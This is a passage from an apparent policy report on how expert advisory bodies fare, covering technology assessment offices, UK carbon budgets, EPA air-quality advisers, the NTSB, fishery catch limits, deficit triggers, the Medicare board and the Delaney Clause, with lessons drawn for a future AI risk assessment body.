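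Delvenne and Parotte's own evidence counts against making offices openly partisan. If IST suffered because people linked it to socialists and Greens, announcing the link would hardly have helped. The Greens supported the office but were outvoted. An openly partisan office would be at risk with every change of government, and Delvenne and Parotte give no example of one that has survived such a change. They could fairly answer that nobody has proved that neutrality saved the surviving offices.

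Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) make a milder version of the argument in *Making the invisible visible*. They ask assessors to disclose the values behind their methods and let participants challenge them, which an office can do without naming any adversaries. In a later handbook chapter, *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, Delvenne and Parotte also soften their position and no longer see a sharp choice between seeking consensus and accepting conflict.

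Rinie van Est, who studies technology assessment at the Rathenau Instituut, describes policymaking as a mixture of power struggles, scientific inquiry and public deliberation in *Thinking parliamentary technology assessment politically* (van Est, 2019). Ideals such as truth, political equality and citizen participation are supposed to guide it, but politicians may accept these ideals, ignore them or work against them. He thinks any parliamentary technology office is very unlikely to find support where most politicians ignore or oppose them.

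Denmark is a difficult case for this view. Its politicians praised independent advice and public participation in an official report, yet still closed the office that provided both. Van Est could reply that he described what an office needs, not what guarantees its survival, or that the politicians' praise was insincere. The second reply is risky because, if the closure itself is the proof that politicians didn't care about these ideals, the theory can explain any closure after it happens but can't predict one.

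The rise of parties that distrust experts also tests the theory. Delvenne and Parotte worried in 2018 about the AfD, which had just entered the Bundestag. The AfD now has a seat in the group that supervises TAB, and a National Rally deputy helped write the French office's report on generative AI. This suggests that politicians will take part in technology assessment for reasons more ordinary than van Est's ideals, such as having a say in what it covers. It doesn't show that either party shares those ideals, or that it would protect its country's office if it came to power.

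Armin Grunwald, the philosopher and physicist who heads TAB, is the most prominent defender of impartiality. According to Lucivero and colleagues, he holds that results are sound only if outside interests do not influence them, the research is broad and unprejudiced, and assessors do not favour any set of values. TAB's division of roles between scientists and politicians follows from these conditions.

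Lucivero and colleagues object that nobody can evaluate a technology without some standard of what is good. Assessors also make choices before they write any conclusions, as TAB did when it left nuclear power stations out of its blackout study. And Grunwald doesn't claim to be neutral about everything. In an interview that Delvenne and Parotte quote in the handbook, he says that technology assessment is "obliged to democracy", specifically a kind that relies on participation and reasoned argument, which Mouffe's followers reject as an ideal. Grunwald was also one of the directors who signed the letter to the Danish parliament, taking a public position when a sister office was in danger.

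Grunwald's rule is useful even though, as these objections show, complete neutrality is impossible. A judge who believes in fair trials is not neutral about justice, yet can still be impartial between the two sides. In the same way, TAB can be committed to democracy and remain impartial between the Greens and the Christian Democrats. Grunwald's position is therefore the strongest of the three as a guide to how assessors should behave, provided they disclose their assumptions. It is weaker as a plan for keeping an office open, because parties that trust an office may still not need it.

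### Being ignored or being closed

An office that avoids conflict may be ignored. Wallonia's science policy council took on technology assessment in 1994 and completed four studies, but neither the parliament nor the government ever requested one, and the council gave up the work in 2002. The Danish Board attracted more interest, but it too depended on a shrinking number of politicians who wanted to hear from an impartial source.

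An office that enters a political dispute gains both attention and enemies, as OTA did with its paper on missile defence. If it takes one side, its allies may protect it, but only while they are in power.

TAB has partly avoided this problem. The Bundestag has a duty to respond to its reports, so they get attention without provoking anyone, and the parties choose its topics together, which makes it hard to dismiss the office as a rival's project. This works for studies that lay out several options and can wait for a consensus. An AI risk assessment body would often have to tell a government that a particular company's model is dangerous, and the company would probably dispute it. That warning would put the experts in a conflict even if they carefully kept out of party politics, and they would need protection that didn't depend on the goodwill of the people they had annoyed.

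## What happens when governments must answer expert advice but may reject it?

Governments adopt most of the advice that the law requires them to answer, but they can take decades to do so, and the duty to answer rarely forces them to act. British ministers have set all seven carbon budgets at the level their advisers recommended, yet have credible plans for less than half of the cuts they promised for 2030. US transport officials must answer accident investigators within 90 days, but railways took about fifty years to install a safety system the investigators wanted. The US Environmental Protection Agency must justify departures from its air quality advisers' recommendations, and courts check its reasons, but two administrations have dismissed all of those advisers.

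| Adviser | Subject of the advice | Who must answer | When | Must a refusal include reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Committee (UK) | Level of each carbon budget | Energy secretary | When setting the budget | Yes |
| Climate Change Committee (UK) | Yearly progress reports | Energy secretary | By 15 October | Only a response to the points raised |
| Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (US) | Air quality standards | EPA | When proposing a standard | Yes |
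| National Transportation Safety Board (US) | Transport safety | Secretary of Transportation | Within 90 days | Yes |

### Britain's carbon budgets

Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the British government must set five-year caps on greenhouse gas emissions, called carbon budgets, about twelve years ahead. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body created by the Act, recommends a level for each budget. Ministers can choose a different level, according to Smeeton in *Analysis*, but under the Act they must then publish their reasons. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the budget before it becomes law.

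In June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, told Parliament he was proposing a seventh budget of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, about 87% below 1990 levels (Miliband 2026). The Committee had recommended the same figure. Earlier governments also followed its advice on the level, allowing for a difference in how they counted shipping in the fifth budget. A government came closest to rejecting the advice in 2011, when ministers disagreed about the fourth budget and accepted it on condition of a review in 2014. The Act lets a government change a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly, and only after consulting the Committee. The Committee saw no case for a change, and the government kept the budget.

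The duty to give reasons probably explains only part of this record. A minister who sets a cap for 2038 will almost certainly have left the job before it applies, and so has little to lose by agreeing. The main parties also shared the goal until recently, and the House of Commons passed the Act in 2008 by 463 votes to 3.

Britain's record of delivering on its targets is patchier. According to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), Britain met its first three carbon budgets and is well on the way to meeting the fourth. Emissions have halved since 1990. But the government set the fourth and fifth budgets before it adopted its 2050 net zero target, so meeting them would still leave the country behind on that target. The Committee found credible plans for 44% of the cuts required to meet Britain's 2030 pledge under the Paris Agreement. The government's plan doesn't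 cover another 17%, although ministers say they are committed to the pledge.

Almost half of the emissions cuts since 2008 came from electricity supply, where households didn't have to replace anything. Progress is slower where they do, as with their heating systems. Fewer than 2% of British homes have a heat pump, and growth in installations in existing homes fell from 56% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. The Climate Change Committee can recommend faster progress every year, but it can't make ministers fund it.

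### How ministers answer the progress reports

Section 37 of the Act, in *Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change*, requires the minister to respond to each yearly progress report by 15 October. Recent governments have taken longer. The UK Government published *Responding to the Climate Change Committee’s (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 Recommendations* (2023) on 30 March 2023, about three months before the Committee's next report. It published *Accelerating to Net Zero* (2024) on 17 December and *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) on 29 October. A minister can extend the deadline by order, so these dates may have been lawful, but that power also makes the deadline a weak constraint.

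A government's response can also overstate how fully it is following the advice. In October 2023 the government claimed to be "partly or fully acting" on 85% of the Committee's priority recommendations, according to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*. It was relying mainly on existing commitments. That June, the Committee had found credible plans for only 25% of the emissions cuts that the government was legally bound to make. Both figures could be right, because "partly acting" can describe almost any amount of action.

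The Committee numbers its recommendations by year, which makes delay easier to spot. Of the 47 priority recommendations to the UK government in its 2026 report, 29 have numbers from 2025. Ministers did not ignore all 29. One was to set the seventh carbon budget at 535 million tonnes, which the Commons approved on the day the report came out. Another was to take policy costs off electricity bills, and the government had removed some of those costs. Still, the list gives opposition parties and journalists something specific to ask about, which a general warning would not.

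### What the courts enforced

The courts have twice ruled against the government's climate plans after environmental groups sued. In July 2022 the High Court found the Net Zero Strategy unlawful for two reasons. The minister had approved it without enough information about what each policy would contribute, and ministers hadn't told Parliament that, by officials' calculations, the measurable policies would deliver only about 95% of the cuts required by the sixth carbon budget. In May 2024 the court rejected the replacement plan because the minister had assumed that every policy would work in full, without being told enough about the risks to each.

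These rulings enforced duties to have an adequate plan and explain it to Parliament, but didn't require anyone to follow the Climate Change Committee's recommendations. By going to court, campaigners got the government to publish a third plan in October 2025, but it projects slower emissions cuts from road transport and buildings than the plan the court had rejected. The Committee attributes this to slow progress so far and weaker policies.

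### Can the Act survive?

The Act has lost its cross-party support. The Commons approved the seventh budget by 329 votes to 93 on 24 June 2026, but every Conservative and Reform UK member who voted opposed it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The day before, the Lords had voted by 61 to 60 to express regret about the budget's effects on energy prices and industry, though this didn't block it, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). By contrast, the sixth budget passed in 2021 without a full Commons debate.

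The Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act if they won the next election (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). A private member's bill, the *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), would repeal it sooner, but such bills rarely pass without government support. The Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee concluded in *Zero sum game* (2026) that the political consensus on climate "has broken down", and blamed a gas price shock and the cost of living.

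The Committee's experts have come under more pressure as a result. In June 2025 their interim chair, Piers Forster, answered opposition attacks on climate policy at the launch of a progress report, according to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2025). He had been interim chair since 2023 because neither Conservative nor Labour ministers had yet appointed a permanent one. Repeal would also remove the Committee's legal basis. But ministers have had the same duties to answer the Committee since 2008, so those duties alone can't explain why the hostility grew so much later. By then the policies had become more expensive, or at least voters had begun to blame them for high bills.

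### Air quality advice and the 2008 ozone standard

The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its national limits on common air pollutants every five years. The seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee examines the evidence and recommends changes. If EPA's proposal differs from the committee's advice in any important respect, EPA must explain why. Companies, states and campaign groups can challenge the final limits in court, where EPA risks losing if its explanation is weak.

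The committee unanimously advised EPA to lower its ozone limit from 0.08 parts per million to between 0.060 and 0.070. In March 2008 EPA chose 0.075. The committee wrote back that it didn't consider this protective enough. Some states and health groups then sued, arguing that the limit was too weak, while Mississippi and industry groups argued that it was too strict.

In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld the limit. The court reasoned that if the experts had found that ozone harms people at a certain concentration, EPA would have needed a scientific reason to disagree. If they were judging how large a safety margin the public should have, EPA could weigh that differently as long as it explained why. The committee hadn't made clear which it was doing, and the court accepted EPA's explanation. The committee's failure to separate assessing a risk from managing it, as the Red Book does, helped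 EPA reject its advice.

An agency that poorly explains why it rejected advice can still lose in court. The same court had ruled in 2009 that EPA failed to justify keeping its annual limit on fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre when the committee wanted 13 or 14. EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012. In 2015, after a new review with newer studies, it also lowered the ozone limit to 0.070, so the committee got the top of its recommended range seven years late.

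### Replacing the advisers

An administration can avoid having to explain why it rejected advice by choosing advisers who agree with it. EPA dismissed the whole committee in 2021, soon after President Biden took office, removing the members the first Trump administration had appointed, according to the American Thoracic Society's *EPA Dismisses Trump Appointed Members From EPA Panels* (2021). The second Trump administration dismissed the committee in January 2025, and members learned by email that the agency was "resetting" the membership (Michigan Public, 2025). The officials responsible gave almost no written explanation even inside the agency, according to Reilly's *‘Do what y’all need to do’* (2025).

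The seats then stayed empty for more than a year. EPA announced replacements in March 2026. They include industry representatives but none of the academic researchers who usually make up most of the committee (Reilly and Guillén, 2026, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*). One replacement, Louis Anthony Cox Jr., chaired the committee during Trump's first term (National Association of Manufacturers, *EPA Appoints New CASAC*). Two nonprofits are now bringing former advisers back together outside the government (Borst, 2026, *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*), but EPA has no duty to explain why it disagrees with these advisers.

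The duty to explain may have made control of the clean air committee more valuable, but advisers not covered by it were hardly safer. EPA also dismissed its Science Advisory Board in both 2021 and 2025, even though it can generally disregard that board's advice without giving reasons. It let its children's health committee lapse when the last terms expired in February 2026.

The dismissals may also weaken the duty in court. A lawyer asked in Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) whether deference to the advisory boards would survive the dismissals. The clean air committee's support has helped EPA defend its technical decisions. If judges come to see the committee as an extension of whoever is president, its advice will carry less weight, whether it supports the agency or opposes it.

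### Safety recommendations after accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't regulate anyone. It sends recommendations to companies, states and federal agencies. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must answer in writing within 90 days. The answer must include a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and reasons for whatever it refuses, according to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires regular updates on every open one.

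According to FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the Secretary also reports to Congress on the department's progress, and the Board sends Congress its comments on that report. In a 2002 law, reproduced by govinfo, Congress told transport officials to "fully comply" with their duty to answer recommendations on pipelines, which suggests that they hadn't always done so.

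The Board grades the answers. One of its labels, listed in PHMSA's *Aviation Recommendations*, is "Open Unacceptable Response". An official who replies on time but plans to do nothing can therefore meet the legal duty and still publicly get a bad grade. The British Committee's numbered list is similarly useful, but a short label is easier to understand.

The Board has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. But the Board itself judges what counts as adoption, and the figure gives a minor change to a manual the same weight as an expensive new system. It also doesn't measure how quickly recipients act. The Board began calling for automatic train control, which can stop a train before a collision, after a crash in Connecticut in 1969. Congress required it only in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it in 2020.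 In the meantime, officials could have met a duty to respond by answering each recommendation without acting on it.

Aviation has similar cases. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had wanted aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby planes, for well over a decade before a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. In 2026 the NTSB compared two bills in Congress. The ROTOR Act would have required the equipment in all the airspace that the NTSB recommended, while the ALERT Act contained no such requirement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has often preferred voluntary measures. The magazine FLYING reported that the FAA offered charter airlines a voluntary safety management programme when the NTSB wanted a mandatory one. The FAA made the programme mandatory in 2024.

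Sometimes the officials have a good reason to refuse. The Board wanted airlines to require a separate seat and restraint for every child under two. The FAA declined in 2005 because some families would drive rather than pay for another ticket, and driving is much more dangerous than flying. The Board was right that a restraint protects a baby in a crash, but the rule could have killed more children than it saved. If the recommendation had taken effect automatically, the FAA might have made this argument too late to stop the rule.

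The Board has also faced political pressure. The White House removed the Board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. No public information linked his removal to a recommendation the government disliked, so the case is poor evidence that the duty to respond puts investigators at risk.

### What could an AI body copy?

An AI risk assessment body could easily adopt the Board's system of numbered recommendations, each with a named recipient, a deadline and a public grade for the response. This would fix the main weakness of the EU's qualified alert, which the AI Office can apparently close without publishing its reasons. The Office could withhold details that would help criminals and still disclose that it had received a warning and whether it planned to act. Unlike British ministers, the recipient shouldn't be able to extend the deadline alone.

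The ozone ruling also suggests that experts should state a risk estimate and its evidence separately from any policy proposal, such as holding back new models in the earlier example of the 15% warning. A regulator that disputed the estimate would then need technical reasons, while one that accepted it could still argue that withholding the models would do more harm than good. Either answer would be legitimate, but readers could see which one the regulator had given.

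The law should also make it harder to replace the experts. Staggered terms and limits on dismissal would stop a new government from removing every expert at once, and a deadline for filling vacancies would stop it from leaving seats empty.

Other features depend on the science changing slowly. EPA's advisers can take years over a review because ozone will still affect lungs in much the same way when they finish. AI advances much faster, so a government response that takes 90 days could arrive when the models in question are already out of date. The 30 days the transport department allows for urgent recommendations would be a better starting point, and the EU's two weeks would be better still if the experts have supplied enough evidence.

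The NTSB also investigates accidents that have already happened, with wreckage to examine and legal powers to demand records. Its methods would suit an incident such as the Hugging Face breach, if investigators could get the developer's logs. They would be less useful for a forecast about a weapon nobody has built.

Britain's carbon budgets are also measured in a settled unit. Anyone can compare 535 million tonnes with what the country emits, even if ministers describe their progress generously. Assessors have no comparable measure of how much an AI model helps a novice. An AI body would therefore do better to recommend steps that outsiders can check, such as an independent test of a model's safeguards by a certain date. If it only asked a regulator to reduce the risk, the regulator could say it was partly doing so, and that would be hard to disprove.

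## What happens when an expert finding triggers action by law?

Legal triggers have worked best when they call for limited action and bind somebody other than the legislature that wrote them. American fishery managers mostly keep to the catch limits their scientists set, and the countries in the Montreal Protocol have repeatedly tightened their controls on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Congress has done much worse at binding itself. It softened or cancelled most of the spending cuts its deficit laws called for, and it abolished a Medicare board before it had any members. A ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals has survived since 1958, but only with a growing list of exceptions.

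| Law | The finding | Who makes it | What the law then requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnuson-Stevens Act, as amended in 2006 (US) | The largest acceptable catch from a fish stock | A regional council's scientific committee | The council may not set a higher limit |
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, 1985 (US) | The forecast deficit is too far above a target | Budget officials | Across-the-board spending cuts |
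| Affordable Care Act, 2010 (US) | Medicare spending per person will grow faster than a target | Medicare's chief actuary | A board's savings plan takes effect unless Congress replaces it |
| Delaney Clause, 1958 (US) | A food additive causes cancer in people or animals | Food and Drug Administration | The agency may not approve the additive |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 (international) | The state of the ozone layer and of substitute chemicals | Expert panels | Nothing, but member countries can vote for tighter controls that bind them all |

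### Catch limits in America and Europe

Eight regional councils manage fishing in US federal waters. Their members include state officials and people from the fishing industry, who often have reasons to want a large catch. In 2006 Congress amended the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main US fisheries law, so that a council can't set a catch limit above the level its own scientific committee recommends. The requirement for catch limits covered all federally managed fisheries by the end of 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ending Overfishing and Rebuilding Fish Stocks in U.S. Federal Waters*.

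According to NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit*, scientists first estimate the catch at which overfishing would begin. The committee then lowers that figure to allow for scientific uncertainty, and the council may adopt the result or something smaller. If the committee recommends 800 tonnes, the council can't set the limit at 900. But federal guidelines let the council choose beforehand what chance of overfishing it will accept, up to 50%, and the committee bases its recommendation on that choice. The council therefore makes the main value judgement and the scientists make the estimate, much as the Red Book recommended.

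In Europe, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) recommends catch limits, the European Commission proposes quotas, and national fisheries ministers set them. EU law required ministers to end overfishing by 2020 but did not require them to keep quotas within the limits scientists recommended. The ministers missed the deadline.

Reported overfishing is less common in the United States than in the EU's north-east Atlantic waters. At the end of 2024, fishing exceeded the sustainable rate for 23 of the 372 US stocks whose status was known, or 6%, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*. The share was about 17% in 2007, before the new limits applied. In the EU's north-east Atlantic waters, it was 31% of 60 assessed stocks in 2024, up from 20% a year earlier but down from 67.5% in 2003, according to the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU*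 (2026).

The two figures cover different sets of stocks. The European one includes only stocks that scientists know well enough to model, which tend to be commercially important. The American list is much longer and includes Caribbean sea urchins and sea cucumbers, so the United States probably looks somewhat better here than it would in a fair comparison.

Fishing quotas are a more direct test. American councils can't set them above the scientific advice, and in 2024 catches stayed within the limit for about 91% of stocks. EU ministers set an average of six in ten quotas above the advice between 2001 and 2019, according to *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas*. *Taking stock 2024* (2024), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, puts the share of EU and shared EU–UK quotas above the advice at 48% in 2020 and 24% in 2024. So ministers moved much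 closer to the advice without a legal ceiling. In October 2026 they raised the central Baltic herring quota by 71% but kept it below the recommended maximum, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026).

Politicians still exceed the scientific advice on fishing quotas mostly where following it is expensive or the evidence is thin. ClientEarth found excessive quotas in 2024 for 46% of the stocks that boats mainly catch by accident, but for only 9% of those they set out to catch. A strict limit on one depleted species can force boats to stop fishing for all the species that swim alongside it. The EU and Britain also followed the advice for 80% of stocks with a full assessment, but for only 56% of those where scientists had less data and recommended caution. Many warnings about AI would also be expensive to follow and based on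 thin evidence.

A ceiling also needs a government that can impose it. Several countries fish the same mackerel but can't agree on how to share the catch, and they set separate quotas. Over 15 years, catches averaged 39% above the scientific advice, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*. Even in the United States, an agency has to close a fishery when boats reach the limit. Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) reports that NOAA Fisheries failed to do this on time in 2025, which left a long-overfished stock exposed to unsustainable fishing for nearly a month.

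### Did the pressure move onto the scientists?

If managers can't exceed the catch limit that scientists recommend, people who want more fish have a reason to try to get that limit raised. After anglers in the Gulf of Mexico complained about short red snapper seasons, Congress paid for a separate count, which in 2020 found roughly three times as many fish as earlier official estimates. The scientific committee then raised its recommended catch. The new count used better methods for some habitats, so the committee may well have been right. But Congress doesn't usually spend millions of dollars on fish counts, and it would have had less reason to fund this one if managers could have ignored the committee.

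European scientists have faced pressure too, even though their advice doesn't bind ministers. In the journal Science, Rainer Froese and colleagues argued that ICES had repeatedly overestimated how many fish there would be the following year, producing what they called "phantom recoveries". The Commission often proposed quotas even higher than ICES advised, and ministers approved them or raised them again, according to GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025). Froese blames national demands for larger catches, which he thinks have compromised every level of decision making. Most members of the ICES working groups come from national fisheries institutes.

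The researchers want a new institution, as independent as a central bank, to set limits that politicians couldn't exceed. The Thünen Institute, Germany's federal fisheries institute, questioned whether this would work. Its *Has European fisheries management systematically failed* describes the researchers' article as an opinion piece that relies on several selected examples. The institute is part of the system being criticized, so it isn't neutral, but Froese's main example, the western Baltic, is a small part of European waters. Flawed models, as well as politics, can lead to over-optimistic forecasts. If politics did play a part, keeping the advice non-binding wasn't enough to protect the scientists from it.

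### Deficit forecasts and the cuts they triggered

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act capped the federal deficit for each year from 1986 to 1991, with the cap falling to zero in the final year. If the forecast deficit exceeded the cap by more than a set margin, usually $10 billion, the law required cuts across most programmes that it didn't exempt. The president's budget office and the Congressional Budget Office each estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, reviewed their work and reported to the president, who had to order the cuts the report specified.

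Mike Synar, an Oklahoma Democrat, challenged the law in court. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike down this part of it. Five of them joined an opinion holding that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who does executive work. Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution, and he was doing executive work because he carried out the law when he decided how much the president had to cut.

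Expert findings can still trigger action under the ruling, but it limits which experts can make them. By the same reasoning, a revived OTA that answered to Congress probably couldn't issue a finding that forced a regulator to restrict AI companies, but an executive agency could. CBO's estimates under the mandates law avoid the problem because they affect only how Congress handles its own bills.

Congress had written a fallback into the Act in case the courts rejected the automatic process. Under the fallback, cuts required a resolution passed by both chambers and signed by the president, like ordinary legislation. Congress used it to confirm the cuts already made for 1986. In 1987 it restored the automatic trigger and gave the decisive estimate to the president's budget office. This satisfied the Constitution, but the forecast now came from an office that worked for one of the politicians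 the law was supposed to restrain. Congress also raised the deficit targets and moved the date for a balanced budget to 1993.

| Fiscal year | Target in the 1985 Act ($ billion) | Target after 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | No change | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | No change | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
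| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The actual deficit exceeded the target every year, and by more than $100 billion in 1990 and 1991. The law allowed this because it tested a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year, not the actual deficit. If officials assumed strong growth and low interest rates, the forecast came out near the target and the cuts were small or unnecessary. Nobody had to make up any excess over the target later. In 1989 Congress also moved a military payday from October to late September, which shifted about $3 billion of spending into a fiscal year that had already passed its test.

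By 1990 a weakening economy and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks had made an optimistic forecast impossible to defend. A realistic forecast meant cuts of about $100 billion. Neither party would accept that, so Congress and President George H. W. Bush agreed on a different package of savings and dropped the fixed targets. The law may still have helped reduce deficits, which fell by about $70 billion between 1986 and 1987 and stayed near the 1987 level for two more years, although economic growth and a temporary rise in tax revenue also contributed.

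The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 has a more sensible test, because it measures only what Congress itself does. The president's budget office keeps a running total of how much new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. If the total shows a cost at the end of a yearly session, the president must order cuts to certain programmes, including up to 4% of Medicare payments. No president ordered these cuts between 2010 and 2025. Nobody needed an optimistic forecast to avoid them, because Congress could cancel them. It left its 2017 tax cuts out of the total, repeatedly postponed the cuts that its 2021 pandemic relief law would have caused, and reset the total to zero in November 2025 after another large tax law.

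Automatic spending cuts do sometimes happen. A 2011 law called for them if a committee of senators and representatives failed to agree on savings. The committee failed, and the cuts began in March 2013. The finding was hard to dispute, because anyone could see whether the committee had a deal. Congress later relaxed the cuts several times for defence and domestic programmes. They lasted longest in Medicare, where they were small, and payments have been 2% lower for most of the years since.

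### The Medicare board that never met

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 tried making action the default while letting Congress override it. Each year Medicare's chief actuary would compare the expected growth in spending per person with a target. If the forecast exceeded the target, the Independent Payment Advisory Board had to propose savings. The health secretary would then carry out the proposal unless Congress passed a plan of its own that saved at least as much. The law barred the board from rationing care, raising premiums or cutting benefits, so most of the savings would have come from cutting payments to doctors, insurers and drug companies.

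The president was to appoint fifteen full-time experts to the board, subject to Senate confirmation, but KFF's *FAQs* (2017) notes that it had no members seven years after the law passed. The mechanism could still work without them, because the health secretary would have had to write a proposal if the board didn't. By July 2017, no proposal had been needed, because the official projection hadn't reached the level that would have triggered action. Mary Grealy of the Healthcare Leadership Council, an industry group, acknowledged this when she urged Congress to abolish the board (Grealy (2017), in *Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program*).

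Those who stood to lose money organised against the board anyway. The board faced "almost universal opposition" from the medical world, according to AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018). The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA, 2018) objected to "non-elected and unaccountable appointees" with sweeping powers to cut payments, and complained that doctors would bear most of the early cuts because hospitals were exempt until 2020. Grealy made the more principled objection that the board didn't respect the right of elected legislators to set Medicare policy.

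The House voted 307 to 111 to repeal the board in November 2017, a margin that Porter (2018) took as a sign that few members would resist. President Trump signed the repeal in February 2018 as part of a larger budget law. The Congressional Budget Office expected the repeal to cost $17.5 billion over ten years, according to AAPC's *New Budget Law Axes Super MedPAC Board*. Axios' *Congress keeps undoing its own efforts to control health care costs* (2018) describes the repeal as one of a series of votes in which both parties weakened their own cost controls.

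The board's opponents assembled the majority they would have needed to override a proposal, but used it to remove the default. They had years to do so because the trigger was already in the statute, and there was not yet a proposal for anyone to defend on its merits. The taxpayers who would have gained from the savings had no comparable lobby.

This design can work, as it did for military base closures. Congress set up commissions whose lists of closures took effect unless it rejected the whole list, and it rejected none of the five lists issued between 1988 and 2005. But Congress authorised those rounds when it wanted closures, and it has refused to authorise another since. Each commission also finished its work quickly. An AI body whose findings triggered action by default, with no end date, would be more like the Medicare board, and a few wealthy companies would be in the position of the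 doctors and hospitals.

### The Delaney Clause and better detection

The Delaney Clause forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of the size of the risk or the additive's benefits. FDA has some discretion over the finding because it must judge whether a cancer test was appropriate. The government dropped its opposition to the clause in 1958 after Congress confirmed that FDA had this discretion. Once FDA finds that an additive causes cancer, though, it has no choice about the ban.

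On 9 March 1977, FDA announced that it had to ban saccharin from food because a Canadian study had confirmed that the sweetener causes cancer in rats. *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (Merrill, 1978) describes public disbelief and demands in Congress to change the law. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and many diabetics and dieters relied on it. Opponents of the ban pointed out that the rats had eaten the equivalent of 800 cans of diet soda a day, according to American Heritage's *1977 25 Years Ago*.

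That comparison made the study sound sillier than it was. Suppose a chemical gives cancer to one person in ten thousand at ordinary doses. A test on a few hundred rats at the same dose would almost certainly miss the effect, yet the chemical could harm thousands of people in a large country. Toxicologists use high doses to make such effects visible. In defending the clause, *Sack Saccharin* (Park, 1977) cited FDA's estimate that saccharin could cause 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year. Supporters of the clause also had a good argument for a fixed rule: regulators who are allowed to weigh benefits against risks will come under constant pressure from the companies that sell the product.

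By May 1977, more than a hundred members of Congress supported reversing the ban. Later that year, Congress passed an 18-month moratorium on it and required a warning label. Congress kept renewing the moratorium until FDA withdrew the proposed ban in 1991. Later research indicated that saccharin causes tumours in rats through a process that doesn't occur in people. The moratorium therefore prevented a ban based on a false alarm, although the legislators who voted for it couldn't have known that at the time.

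Better chemistry caused a slower problem by bringing far more food under the same law. In the 1950s, laboratories could usually find residues of a few parts per million. Within a few decades they could often find parts per billion, so they detected chemicals in food that had once seemed free of them.

Congress and the regulators responded by narrowing which findings triggered a ban. In 1962 Congress allowed farmers to give cancer-causing drugs to livestock if approved tests found no residue in the meat. As tests improved, FDA redefined "no residue" as an amount that posed a negligible risk. It also decided that a cancer-causing impurity didn't necessarily make the whole additive illegal. But in 1987 a federal appeals court stopped FDA from allowing a dye, even though the agency had put its lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion. In 1992 another court refused to let EPA ignore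 tiny risks from pesticides in processed food, and in 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause. *The 37 year history of the Delaney Clause* (1996) also describes lawsuits against agencies that didn't apply the law strictly.

Regulators can also put off the finding. FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because it caused cancer in rats, but didn't withdraw its approval for food until January 2025, after campaigners petitioned it. An earlier petition forced FDA to act against several artificial flavourings. FDLI's *Food Additive Reform* describes how the agency published detailed assessments showing that the flavourings posed no risk to public health, then said the clause required it to act anyway.

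An AI law could have the same problem if it banned every model that gave "any" help with a biological weapon. As their tests improved, researchers would detect smaller effects, and would eventually find some in almost every capable model. The law would need to set a minimum level of harm, and somebody would have to keep that level up to date.

### How the Montreal Protocol divides the work

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels regularly review the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its damage, and the available substitutes for the chemicals responsible. Their findings don't trigger any action by law, and the member countries decide whether to tighten the controls. Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, the countries receive any proposal at least six months before the meeting and must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote.

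An adjustment binds every member of the treaty, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, according to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. No parliament has to ratify it. But this fast procedure covers only chemicals the treaty already controls. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

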